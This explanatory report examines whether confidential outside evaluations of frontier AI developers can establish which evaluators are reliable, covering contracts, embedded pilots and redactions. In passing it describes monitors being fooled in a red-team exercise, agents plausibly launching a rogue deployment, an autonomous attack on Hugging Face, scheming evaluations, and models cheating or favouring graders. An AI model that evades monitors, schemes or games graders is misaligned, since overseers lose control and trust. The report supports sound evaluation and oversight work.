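# Whether confidential AI evaluations can build cumulative knowledge of auditor quality

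## What outside evaluators do and what their agreements let them publish

The developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, let outside organisations, called evaluators, test those models and examine how the developers manage the models' risks. Evaluators try to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone plan dangerous laboratory work, can break into computer networks, or deceives the people who are supposed to control it.

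Much outside evaluation of AI systems happens under confidentiality agreements. The developer sees the evaluator's findings, a board committee may see them too, and the public sees only part of them. That makes it hard to learn, over years and many evaluations, which evaluators are reliable. People can judge a weather forecaster because they see both the forecast and the weather, but they often see neither an AI evaluator's full findings nor whether those findings were correct. There are broadly three remedies: publishing the results, showing them in full to a few trusted bodies, or testing evaluators on cases whose answers are already known. How well any of these could work depends on what evaluators do and on the agreements they have signed.

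### The evaluators and who pays them

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) can do, whether they might attempt something harmful, and whether a company's safeguards would stop them. Some of its work uses standard benchmarks, and some is closer to a staged break-in. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model to test the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which are roughly the human counterpart of a model's written reasoning.

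Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which it defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Scheming research* lists evaluations including tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark, both from 2026. The results went into system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended), and also investigates incidents.

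The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names both as collaborators but lists their work separately from the company's third-party assessments, so the contract terms in that post may not apply to them.

Outside evaluators receive support from AI companies and from donors. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, and some decline it. The company states that no payment depends on the result. METR credits donors for its recent hiring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

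A payment rule doesn't remove the evaluator's dependence on the developer, though. No evaluator can test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, so even one that takes no money could lose access to the next model by annoying the developer.

### What it means for an evaluator to be good

Auditor quality, a term from financial auditing, has four parts when applied to AI evaluators, including the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If a developer's safeguards contain ten real weaknesses and the evaluator finds six, its detection rate is 60 per cent. If it also examines twenty safeguards that work properly and reports a problem with two, its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. Anyone judging the evaluator needs both numbers, because an evaluator that reported a problem with every safeguard would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

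Calibration is how closely an evaluator's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence should be right. The remaining part is reporting, which is whether an evaluator that found six weaknesses includes all six in its report or only four.

Scoring a verdict means comparing it with the ground truth, or what was actually the case, and some verdicts can be checked this way. Suppose an evaluator writes, with 90 per cent confidence, that a particular model cannot break out of a particular test environment in a hundred attempts. Anyone who has the model and the environment can run the hundred attempts, and if the model gets out, the verdict was wrong. One such miss is weak evidence about the quality of an evaluator who was only 90 per cent sure, but a string of them would be strong evidence.

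Some verdicts cannot be counted as hits or misses in an evaluator's track record, meaning its past verdicts matched with the ground truth. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo Research reported no evidence that the model "poses substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines." This wording is careful and probably useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, but it is very hard to think of an event that would prove it wrong. If no catastrophe follows, the risk could still have been either low or moderately high. If the model does scheme one day, the statement could still be correct, because Apollo claimed only that it had found no evidence of a substantial increase in risk and put no number on "substantially."

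Confidentiality obscures reporting more than any other part of an evaluator's work. When a published evaluation describes no serious flaw, there are four possible explanations: there was no flaw, the evaluator missed it, the evaluator found it but left it out, or the evaluator wrote it up and the developer removed it. Only the second and third reflect badly on the evaluator. The published evaluation looks the same in all four cases, so whether a reader can tell them apart depends largely on the contract.

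### The terms OpenAI published in 2025

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators who test models before release. It called them illustrative, so individual agreements may differ. The evaluator is called a "Supplier" in two passages and a "Receiving Party" in another, which suggests that the excerpts come from more than one document.

The agreement defines confidential information broadly. The definition covers anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the evaluator gets access to through the work, the evaluator's own output (the "Supplier Work Product"), and the terms of the agreement. Another clause adds all models that OpenAI has not released to the general public, their outputs, and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. An evaluator's findings about such a model are therefore OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the evaluator makes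 them.

The evaluator may use its work for research, academic publication and teaching if the use is not commercial, it discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written consent, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing beforehand. This is a strong form of publication review because OpenAI can refuse as well as comment. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published does not limit its grounds for refusal.

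Confidentiality lapses two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. The evaluator may also use information that is already public, that it knew before, that it got legitimately from someone else, or that it worked out independently. It may disclose what a law or court order requires, while trying to keep the disclosure narrow.

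A two-year wait is useless to anyone who hopes to stop a dangerous release, since OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than a year. The wait matters less for building an auditor's track record, because old verdicts can still be scored later. The trade-secret exception is a bigger obstacle to a track record, because the evidence behind a safety verdict is often details of how the company trains its models, which are also what the company is most likely to regard as a trade secret.

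OpenAI's terms exempt results from the public version of a model from confidentiality, but expressly exclude results from versions it never released. Yet evaluators often work on early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and on copies with fewer safety measures. If an evaluator finds a dangerous behaviour in a checkpoint and OpenAI corrects it before launch, the evaluator needs OpenAI's approval for at least two years to tell anyone. The terms therefore put the tightest limits on disclosing the successes that would best demonstrate a high detection rate.

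In practice OpenAI has let evaluators publish a good deal. It cites METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on the model o1 and one on GPT-5 by the security firm Irregular, all published after its review. It was also unusually open about gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing it, OpenAI retrained copies to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do with the model. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked evaluators to review its methods and results. Over several weeks it shared its data and collected recommendations. It then recorded in its paper and system card which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Most of the later arrangements do not include such a response to evaluators.

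### METR's report on four developers

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and the developers had less control over the final text than before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and to a wide range of non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally.

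METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but they received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments. METR's central conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not the means to make it highly robust.

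METR states at the top of the report that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions. This helps readers with the problem of the four explanations, because it largely rules out the possibility that the developer removed the decisive finding. However, the statement depends on METR's judgement of what was important. METR disclosed that it noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, that it had a "relatively high bar" for pushing back against redactions, and that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

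METR disclosed other concessions. Any company could leave the exercise silently any time before it approved non-public information for the report. METR dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR attributed these choices to its reliance on good working relationships. It stood by its conclusions and wrote that future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

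As far as anyone can tell, all four companies stayed in, but a fifth could have dropped out without leaving a trace. This is a minor worry for a single report but a serious one for a record of many reports, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to leave. The evaluated companies would then be selecting which of an evaluator's cases were published, and nobody outside could count the missing ones.

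### Working inside the developer

The arrangements changed again in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and alarmed people well beyond the field. In September Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access". Both promises are for embedded evaluation, where outside staff work within the developer and can use some of its internal systems and records.

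Embedded evaluators learn a lot from conversation, and OpenAI has been in a public dispute over what its employees may share with outsiders. At the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of violating its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), relaying reports by the Wall Street Journal and CNBC, adds that the researchers allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation. It also reports that OpenAI described a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the researchers' safety concerns had played a part in the dismissals.

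Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they leaked to the press or dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when, they write, the company was still developing its policies. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and they write that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through her access to an executive's mailbox. She had already asked the company to remove that access, and she reported the incident within minutes. An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety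 organisations. Staff who have to guess what they may share will probably tell an evaluator less than the rules allow.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, on the most generous terms that any of these developers has described. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified,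 as long as it does not reveal what the redaction covers.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a developer can remove without a veto. The assessment examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR noted that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post. That right is broader than the categories in the October announcement, so the assessment may have run under separate terms. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their content.

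METR concluded publicly that Anthropic's models are probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. The public can't check how METR reached these conclusions, which matters more than usual because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent team might have read the same evidence differently, and readers of the public version can't tell whether it would have.

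A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report on the company. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, replied on 4 December and declined to supply either the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. In a letter with the same title sent that day, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report, but does not rule out sharing it privately with a body that has a duty of scrutiny.

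### OpenAI's pilots of November 2026

OpenAI's own programme followed on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that analyses the internal workings of models. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

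Transluce has set out its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety case documentation (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough). They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

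Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about internal-only models, even if its staff find something alarming.

Transluce will still give a complete, unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is also the final step in resolving disputes about access or redactions. In principle, a few people could therefore judge Transluce by comparing everything it found with what OpenAI later learned about its models, but those people would sit on the board of the organisation Transluce had evaluated.

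Transluce also secured the right to disclose the conditions of its evaluation. It can publish what access it had, what OpenAI refused, and what OpenAI redacted, even where the findings stay private. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency". Transluce will follow the AEF-1 reporting standard and report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions.

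Apollo's pilot is bigger, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Apollo plans two public reports. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

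The rules for conversations are stricter. Apollo cannot publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. The attestation requirement is presumably meant to keep careless remarks out of public reports, and it does protect accuracy. But it also prevents Apollo from publishing an engineer's candid concerns if OpenAI won't confirm them and Apollo can't verify them another way. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

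Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

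By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, head of research at OpenAI, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks (Faisal, 2026). Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the claims in question. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

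The terms OpenAI published in 2025 make the agreement itself confidential, so an evaluator in Apollo's position would have had trouble saying any of this under them. The dispute bears directly on Apollo's future record. If Apollo examines one part of one training run and reports no subversion, a reader who knows the scope will treat that as weak evidence about the model and won't blame Apollo if a problem later turns up elsewhere. A reader who doesn't know the scope could easily take the report as strong evidence and then blame Apollo for missing the problem.

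### What an outsider can see

For the two OpenAI pilots, which have yet to report, the table gives what the announced terms permit.

| Arrangement | That it took place | Conditions | Method | Verdict | Evidence | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's printed terms, 2025 | With OpenAI's approval | OpenAI printed excerpts; the evaluator must keep its own agreement confidential | With written approval | With written approval | With written approval | At OpenAI's choice, as with gpt-oss |
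| METR's report on four developers | Yes, for companies that did not withdraw | Yes, including METR's concessions | Yes | Yes, with few comparisons between companies | What each company approved | Comments on a draft, which led to minor edits |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, including the extent of redaction | In part | Yes | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Broad agreement, in a letter to Parliament |
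| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes | Yes, including refused requests | Yes, after redaction | For released models only | For released models, after redaction | Not part of the announced terms |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes | Yes, including refused attestations | Yes | Yes, in two reports | After redaction; employees' remarks need attestation or independent support | So far, only on the scope of access |

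## The case for publishing results

Some researchers, including several evaluators, argue that outsiders can judge an evaluator only if they can examine its findings and evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't work out safety standards while it depends on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. The argument starts from the fact that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. Developers also rarely make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or falsify.

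A financial auditor's signature is informative even when the working papers stay private, because accountants broadly agree on how to do an audit. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so a verdict alone gives readers little idea whether another competent team would reach the same conclusion.

Developers have this problem too. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Lama Ahmad, who led OpenAI's work with outside testers, said at an October 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for which evaluators were trustworthy and in what areas.

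### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring evaluators inside, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, all in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

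1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. No developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to "share how conclusions differ among evaluators and between evaluators and company employees".
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should let them speak freely to the board and publish both findings and evidence.
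4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The third condition permits redaction only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety, and it requires a time limit on the redaction process. A developer could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. But these grounds may be broader than they look, because a company could plausibly call nearly anything that might help a competitor intellectual property. The risk of helping competitors was Anthropic's reason for its redactions to METR's November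 assessment. Much would depend on who decides which interests are critical, which the letter does not specify.

The second condition bears most directly on auditor quality. If two evaluators answer the same question differently, at least one is wrong, and readers can start to find out which. The signatories who run evaluation organisations would gain work if developers accepted the letter. But they are also asking for their own disagreements to be public, which an evaluator worried about its record would have reason to avoid.

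### What outsiders would need to see

To judge evaluators, outsiders have to check their methods, compare different evaluators' answers to the same question, check their verdicts against later events, and notice when findings are missing. Checking methods requires nearly full publication, but the other tasks mostly require less.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what the evaluator measured and what claims the measurement supports. In Batalis's example from biology, a test shows that treated cells contain less of a protein. The treatment may suppress the protein's production, as the researchers conclude, or the cells may be breaking it down faster. Similarly, an evaluator who reports that a model refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests has measured only its responses to those requests, and a determined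 person would try others.

Several groups have worked out what a report should contain so that readers can ask such questions. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting what a test covers, how the testers ran it and how the results affected decisions. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template that adds the evaluators' expertise, how they were chosen, their pay and conflicts of interest, and the access, time and computing power they had.

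Even with a good description of the method, readers can't choose between interpretations of ambiguous evidence without seeing it, and much of the evidence in METR's Anthropic assessment was ambiguous. Two years earlier, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) similarly complained in *HELM Safety* that the wider research community could not corroborate the results of pre-release tests that Apollo, METR and others had run on Anthropic and OpenAI models.

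Readers can compare evaluators without seeing transcripts, but they need each verdict, the exact question, the model version and the test conditions. Evaluators have sometimes withheld some of this information. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published results for five models without identifying them, as Kaiyom and colleagues point out, so nobody could compare its results with another evaluator's.

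Publishing results will not let readers compare evaluators if each one studies something different. OpenAI has given each of its four embedded evaluators its own focus. METR and Apollo will both look at misbehaviour in training, but they may not examine the same runs. The letter's call to share disagreements would achieve little unless developers also asked two evaluators the same question.

To match a verdict with later events, outsiders need a dated verdict that is specific enough to be wrong, a statement of its scope, and a reliable account of what happened afterwards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design that would supply such a verdict. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. This partly answers Cotra's complaint that developers make few checkable claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will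 assess the claim, quoted by Mowshowitz, that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". One confirmed attempt from the period would disprove it. Apollo will also assess the claim that training did not incentivise subversion, which would be much harder to refute.

The Hugging Face incident shows why the statement of scope is needed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the incident, an attack that arose much earlier in development. The argument suits Apollo, which wants embedded access, but if it is right, the attack should not count as a miss for anyone who tested only the final version.

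Records of what later goes wrong with evaluated models are also incomplete. Many researchers who find flaws in AI systems do not report them because they lack legal protection and a proper channel, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Others tell only one developer, even though other developers' models have the same flaw. A favourable verdict on a flawed model looks correct until somebody reports the flaw. Publishing every evaluator's report would therefore supply the verdicts for a track record, but not all the evidence needed to check whether they were right.

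### How selective release distorts a record

Suppose an evaluator writes ten reports, four of them critical, and the developer allows publication of all six favourable reports but only one critical one. Even if all seven published reports are accurate, the public will infer that this evaluator finds fault about 14 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

More generally, let *c* be the share of reports that are critical and *r* the share of critical reports that the developer clears for publication. If the developer clears every favourable report, the critical share of published reports is *rc* / (*rc* + 1 − *c*). Here *c* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.25, which gives 0.1 / 0.7, or one in seven.

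The evaluator's apparent detection rate also falls. Suppose each report covers one system, all four critical reports were right, and one of the favourable reports missed a real flaw. The evaluator then caught four of five flawed systems, or 80 per cent. The published reports cover only two flawed systems, one caught and one missed, so the rate appears to be 50 per cent.

A second evaluator examines the same ten systems and catches only one of the five flaws. It writes nine favourable reports and one critical one, and the developer clears all ten for publication. The two evaluators' public records look similar, with 14 and 10 per cent of their published reports critical, although the first evaluator found four times as many flaws.

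Readers can notice a problem with the published record without seeing the withheld reports. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reports and only seven are published, one of them critical. If the evaluator may disclose the total, readers know that between one and four of the ten were critical. If it may also disclose that all three withheld reports were critical, readers know that the share was four in ten, and the developer has disclosed no technical detail. They still can't score the three withheld verdicts, because they don't know what each one claimed.

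Apollo's terms at OpenAI address this kind of selection by ruling out the redaction of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But they allow OpenAI to redact the evidence behind a critical finding, which would make the finding less persuasive.

Evaluators can also hold back findings themselves, for fear of losing a client or a funder. Stanford HAI reports that at the 2024 workshop Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. Disclosing who pays is a partial safeguard. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 6 per cent of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Readers can take this into account when they weigh its verdicts on those two companies. But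 funding figures cannot show whether an evaluator left something out. Someone would have to search the underlying transcripts and data to find that out.

### Publishing dangerous details

A report that explains how an evaluator got a model to help with a chemical weapon could teach its readers to do the same. Evaluators share this worry. Apollo Research, one of the main proponents of public assessments, starts every new project at its most restrictive level of privacy and loosens it only with good reason, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

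One reply is that evaluators can publish methods and results without the dangerous material. McCaslin and colleagues, two of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, started their reporting standard with chemical and biological tests, where the hazard is among the greatest. Gray Swan goes further with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, publishing every result from its tests of models for harmful capabilities, with 78 model reports so far. It keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. On its chemical weapons benchmark, a single attempt to get round the safeguards succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

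Those figures let a reader compare the two models, but they are much less useful for judging Gray Swan, because outsiders can't check whether the private questions ask for dangerous help or whether the scoring is sound. Keeping the questions private deals with the hazard, but it also prevents the check on method that the case for publication most depends on.

Another reply is that publication can be delayed. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. Stanford CRFM wants a similar coordinated process for AI. Developers seem willing to accept the principle. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published four days after the open letter, include time to fix problems before findings are published.

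Delaying publication works well for a flaw that the developer can repair. It does little when people have already downloaded the model's weights, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Delay also makes it harder to keep a track record, because once the developer has repaired the flaw, outsiders can reproduce the finding only if someone has preserved the old version.

The objection that published findings could help malicious readers is strong for chemical, biological and cyber findings and weaker elsewhere. For example, Gray Swan publishes how often models cheat on ordinary tasks (8 per cent of runs for Gemini 4 Neon), and a malicious reader would learn little from the details. The objection therefore justifies leaving some evidence out of some published reports, but it gives no reason to hide that a report exists or, usually, whether it was critical.

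### Whether developers would still grant access

Developers could respond to tougher publication terms by letting in fewer evaluators or showing them less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. If tougher terms reduced that access further, the public would get complete reports on shallower evaluations.

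Developers also have reason to fear publicity. NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic raised concern about AI that builds more powerful AI, and that some people in the field are calling for new regulation. Another developer might reasonably hesitate to agree to a similar assessment.

Advocates can point out that unwelcome findings have not ended access so far. Within six months of METR's May 2026 report on four developers, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let METR look deeper. According to Apollo Research, its earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI still chose Apollo for its pilot. These cases are decent evidence that one critical report does not end an evaluator's access. They are weaker evidence about publishing in full, because METR dropped some unflattering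 claims to protect its relationships, and an evaluator that developers had quietly stopped inviting would be hard to spot.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter also calls for codified, enforced standards that apply the same conditions to all frontier developers. Under common rules, a developer would gain less by seeking out a discreet evaluator. Without them, advocates have to rely on public promises, which have proved unreliable. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote on X that Altman's pledge of employee-like access was "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", NPR reports.

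Technical methods may help developers whose main concern is leaks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based methods that would keep the developer's model private from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests private from the developer. Such methods could let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it. They would not reassure a developer more worried about what the evaluation finds.

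## The case for showing results only to a few trusted bodies

An alternative to publication is to have a few trusted bodies judge evaluators on everyone else's behalf. A developer's board, a regulator or an insurer would read an evaluator's full reports, watch what later happened to the models, and stop relying on evaluators that were repeatedly wrong. The public would see only the consequences, such as which evaluators were still accredited.

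Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan of this kind in *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They define "frontier AI auditing" as outside evaluation of the leading developers, in which the evaluators have deep access to non-public information. They argue that publication alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Other industries let independent reviewers see such details and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on.

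### Why confidentiality might improve evaluations

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with deeper access miss fewer dangerous capabilities, because they can use methods that don't work from outside, such as examining a model's internal activity. More time and context also reduce false alarms, since evaluators can rerun a surprising test before reporting it. But this access also worries developers, because an evaluator who can study a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and one who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries usually address such risks with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

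In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the company showed METR evidence which it was unwilling to publish. It would probably have shown less if it had been obliged to publish whatever METR saw. Confidentiality should also make staff franker, because an engineer who thinks a safeguard is flimsy has less to fear from telling someone who can't quote the remark. This effect on staff is plausible, but the case for it in AI rests mostly on common sense.

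Confidentiality doesn't guarantee evaluators access, however. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers set up, has reported on its members' practices in third-party assessments. It says effective assessments involve "only the minimum information necessary", along with confidentiality agreements and strict data handling. A developer can therefore insist on confidentiality and still show evaluators very little. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

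Evaluators also have information to protect. If a developer's training data comes to include an evaluator's test questions, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* extends this concern to the evaluator's methods and scoring rules, which a developer could also train towards. It gives the example of Volkswagen. The US regulator had published its emissions test procedure, and Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from details such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the emissions controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

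Evaluators normally reach a proprietary model through the developer's own servers, so the developer may be able to record every question. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, responded by testing OpenAI's model o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and holding back their fully private set. A developer's board is a poor choice of scorekeeper because it belongs to the organisation that shouldn't see the evaluator's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy* suggests a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets, or an accreditation body that approves evaluators. It also acknowledges that keeping methods from the developer can make an evaluation less effective. Anthropic once concluded that METR, then called ARC Evals, would have found more concerning behaviour if Anthropic had known more about METR's approach and could have helped.

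The remaining premise is that the trusted body can track how well auditors perform. Sharing every report with that body has a clear advantage over publishing only some of them. Selective release can't mislead a body that reads every report, and that body also sees the flaws the developer fixed before launch.

### Assurance levels and attested summaries

A scorekeeper needs to know what each evaluation could reasonably have found. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an evaluator checked and how much it took on trust. The group calls its own cost estimates very uncertain.

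| Level | Time and access | What the evaluator could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, unredacted safety cases, staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
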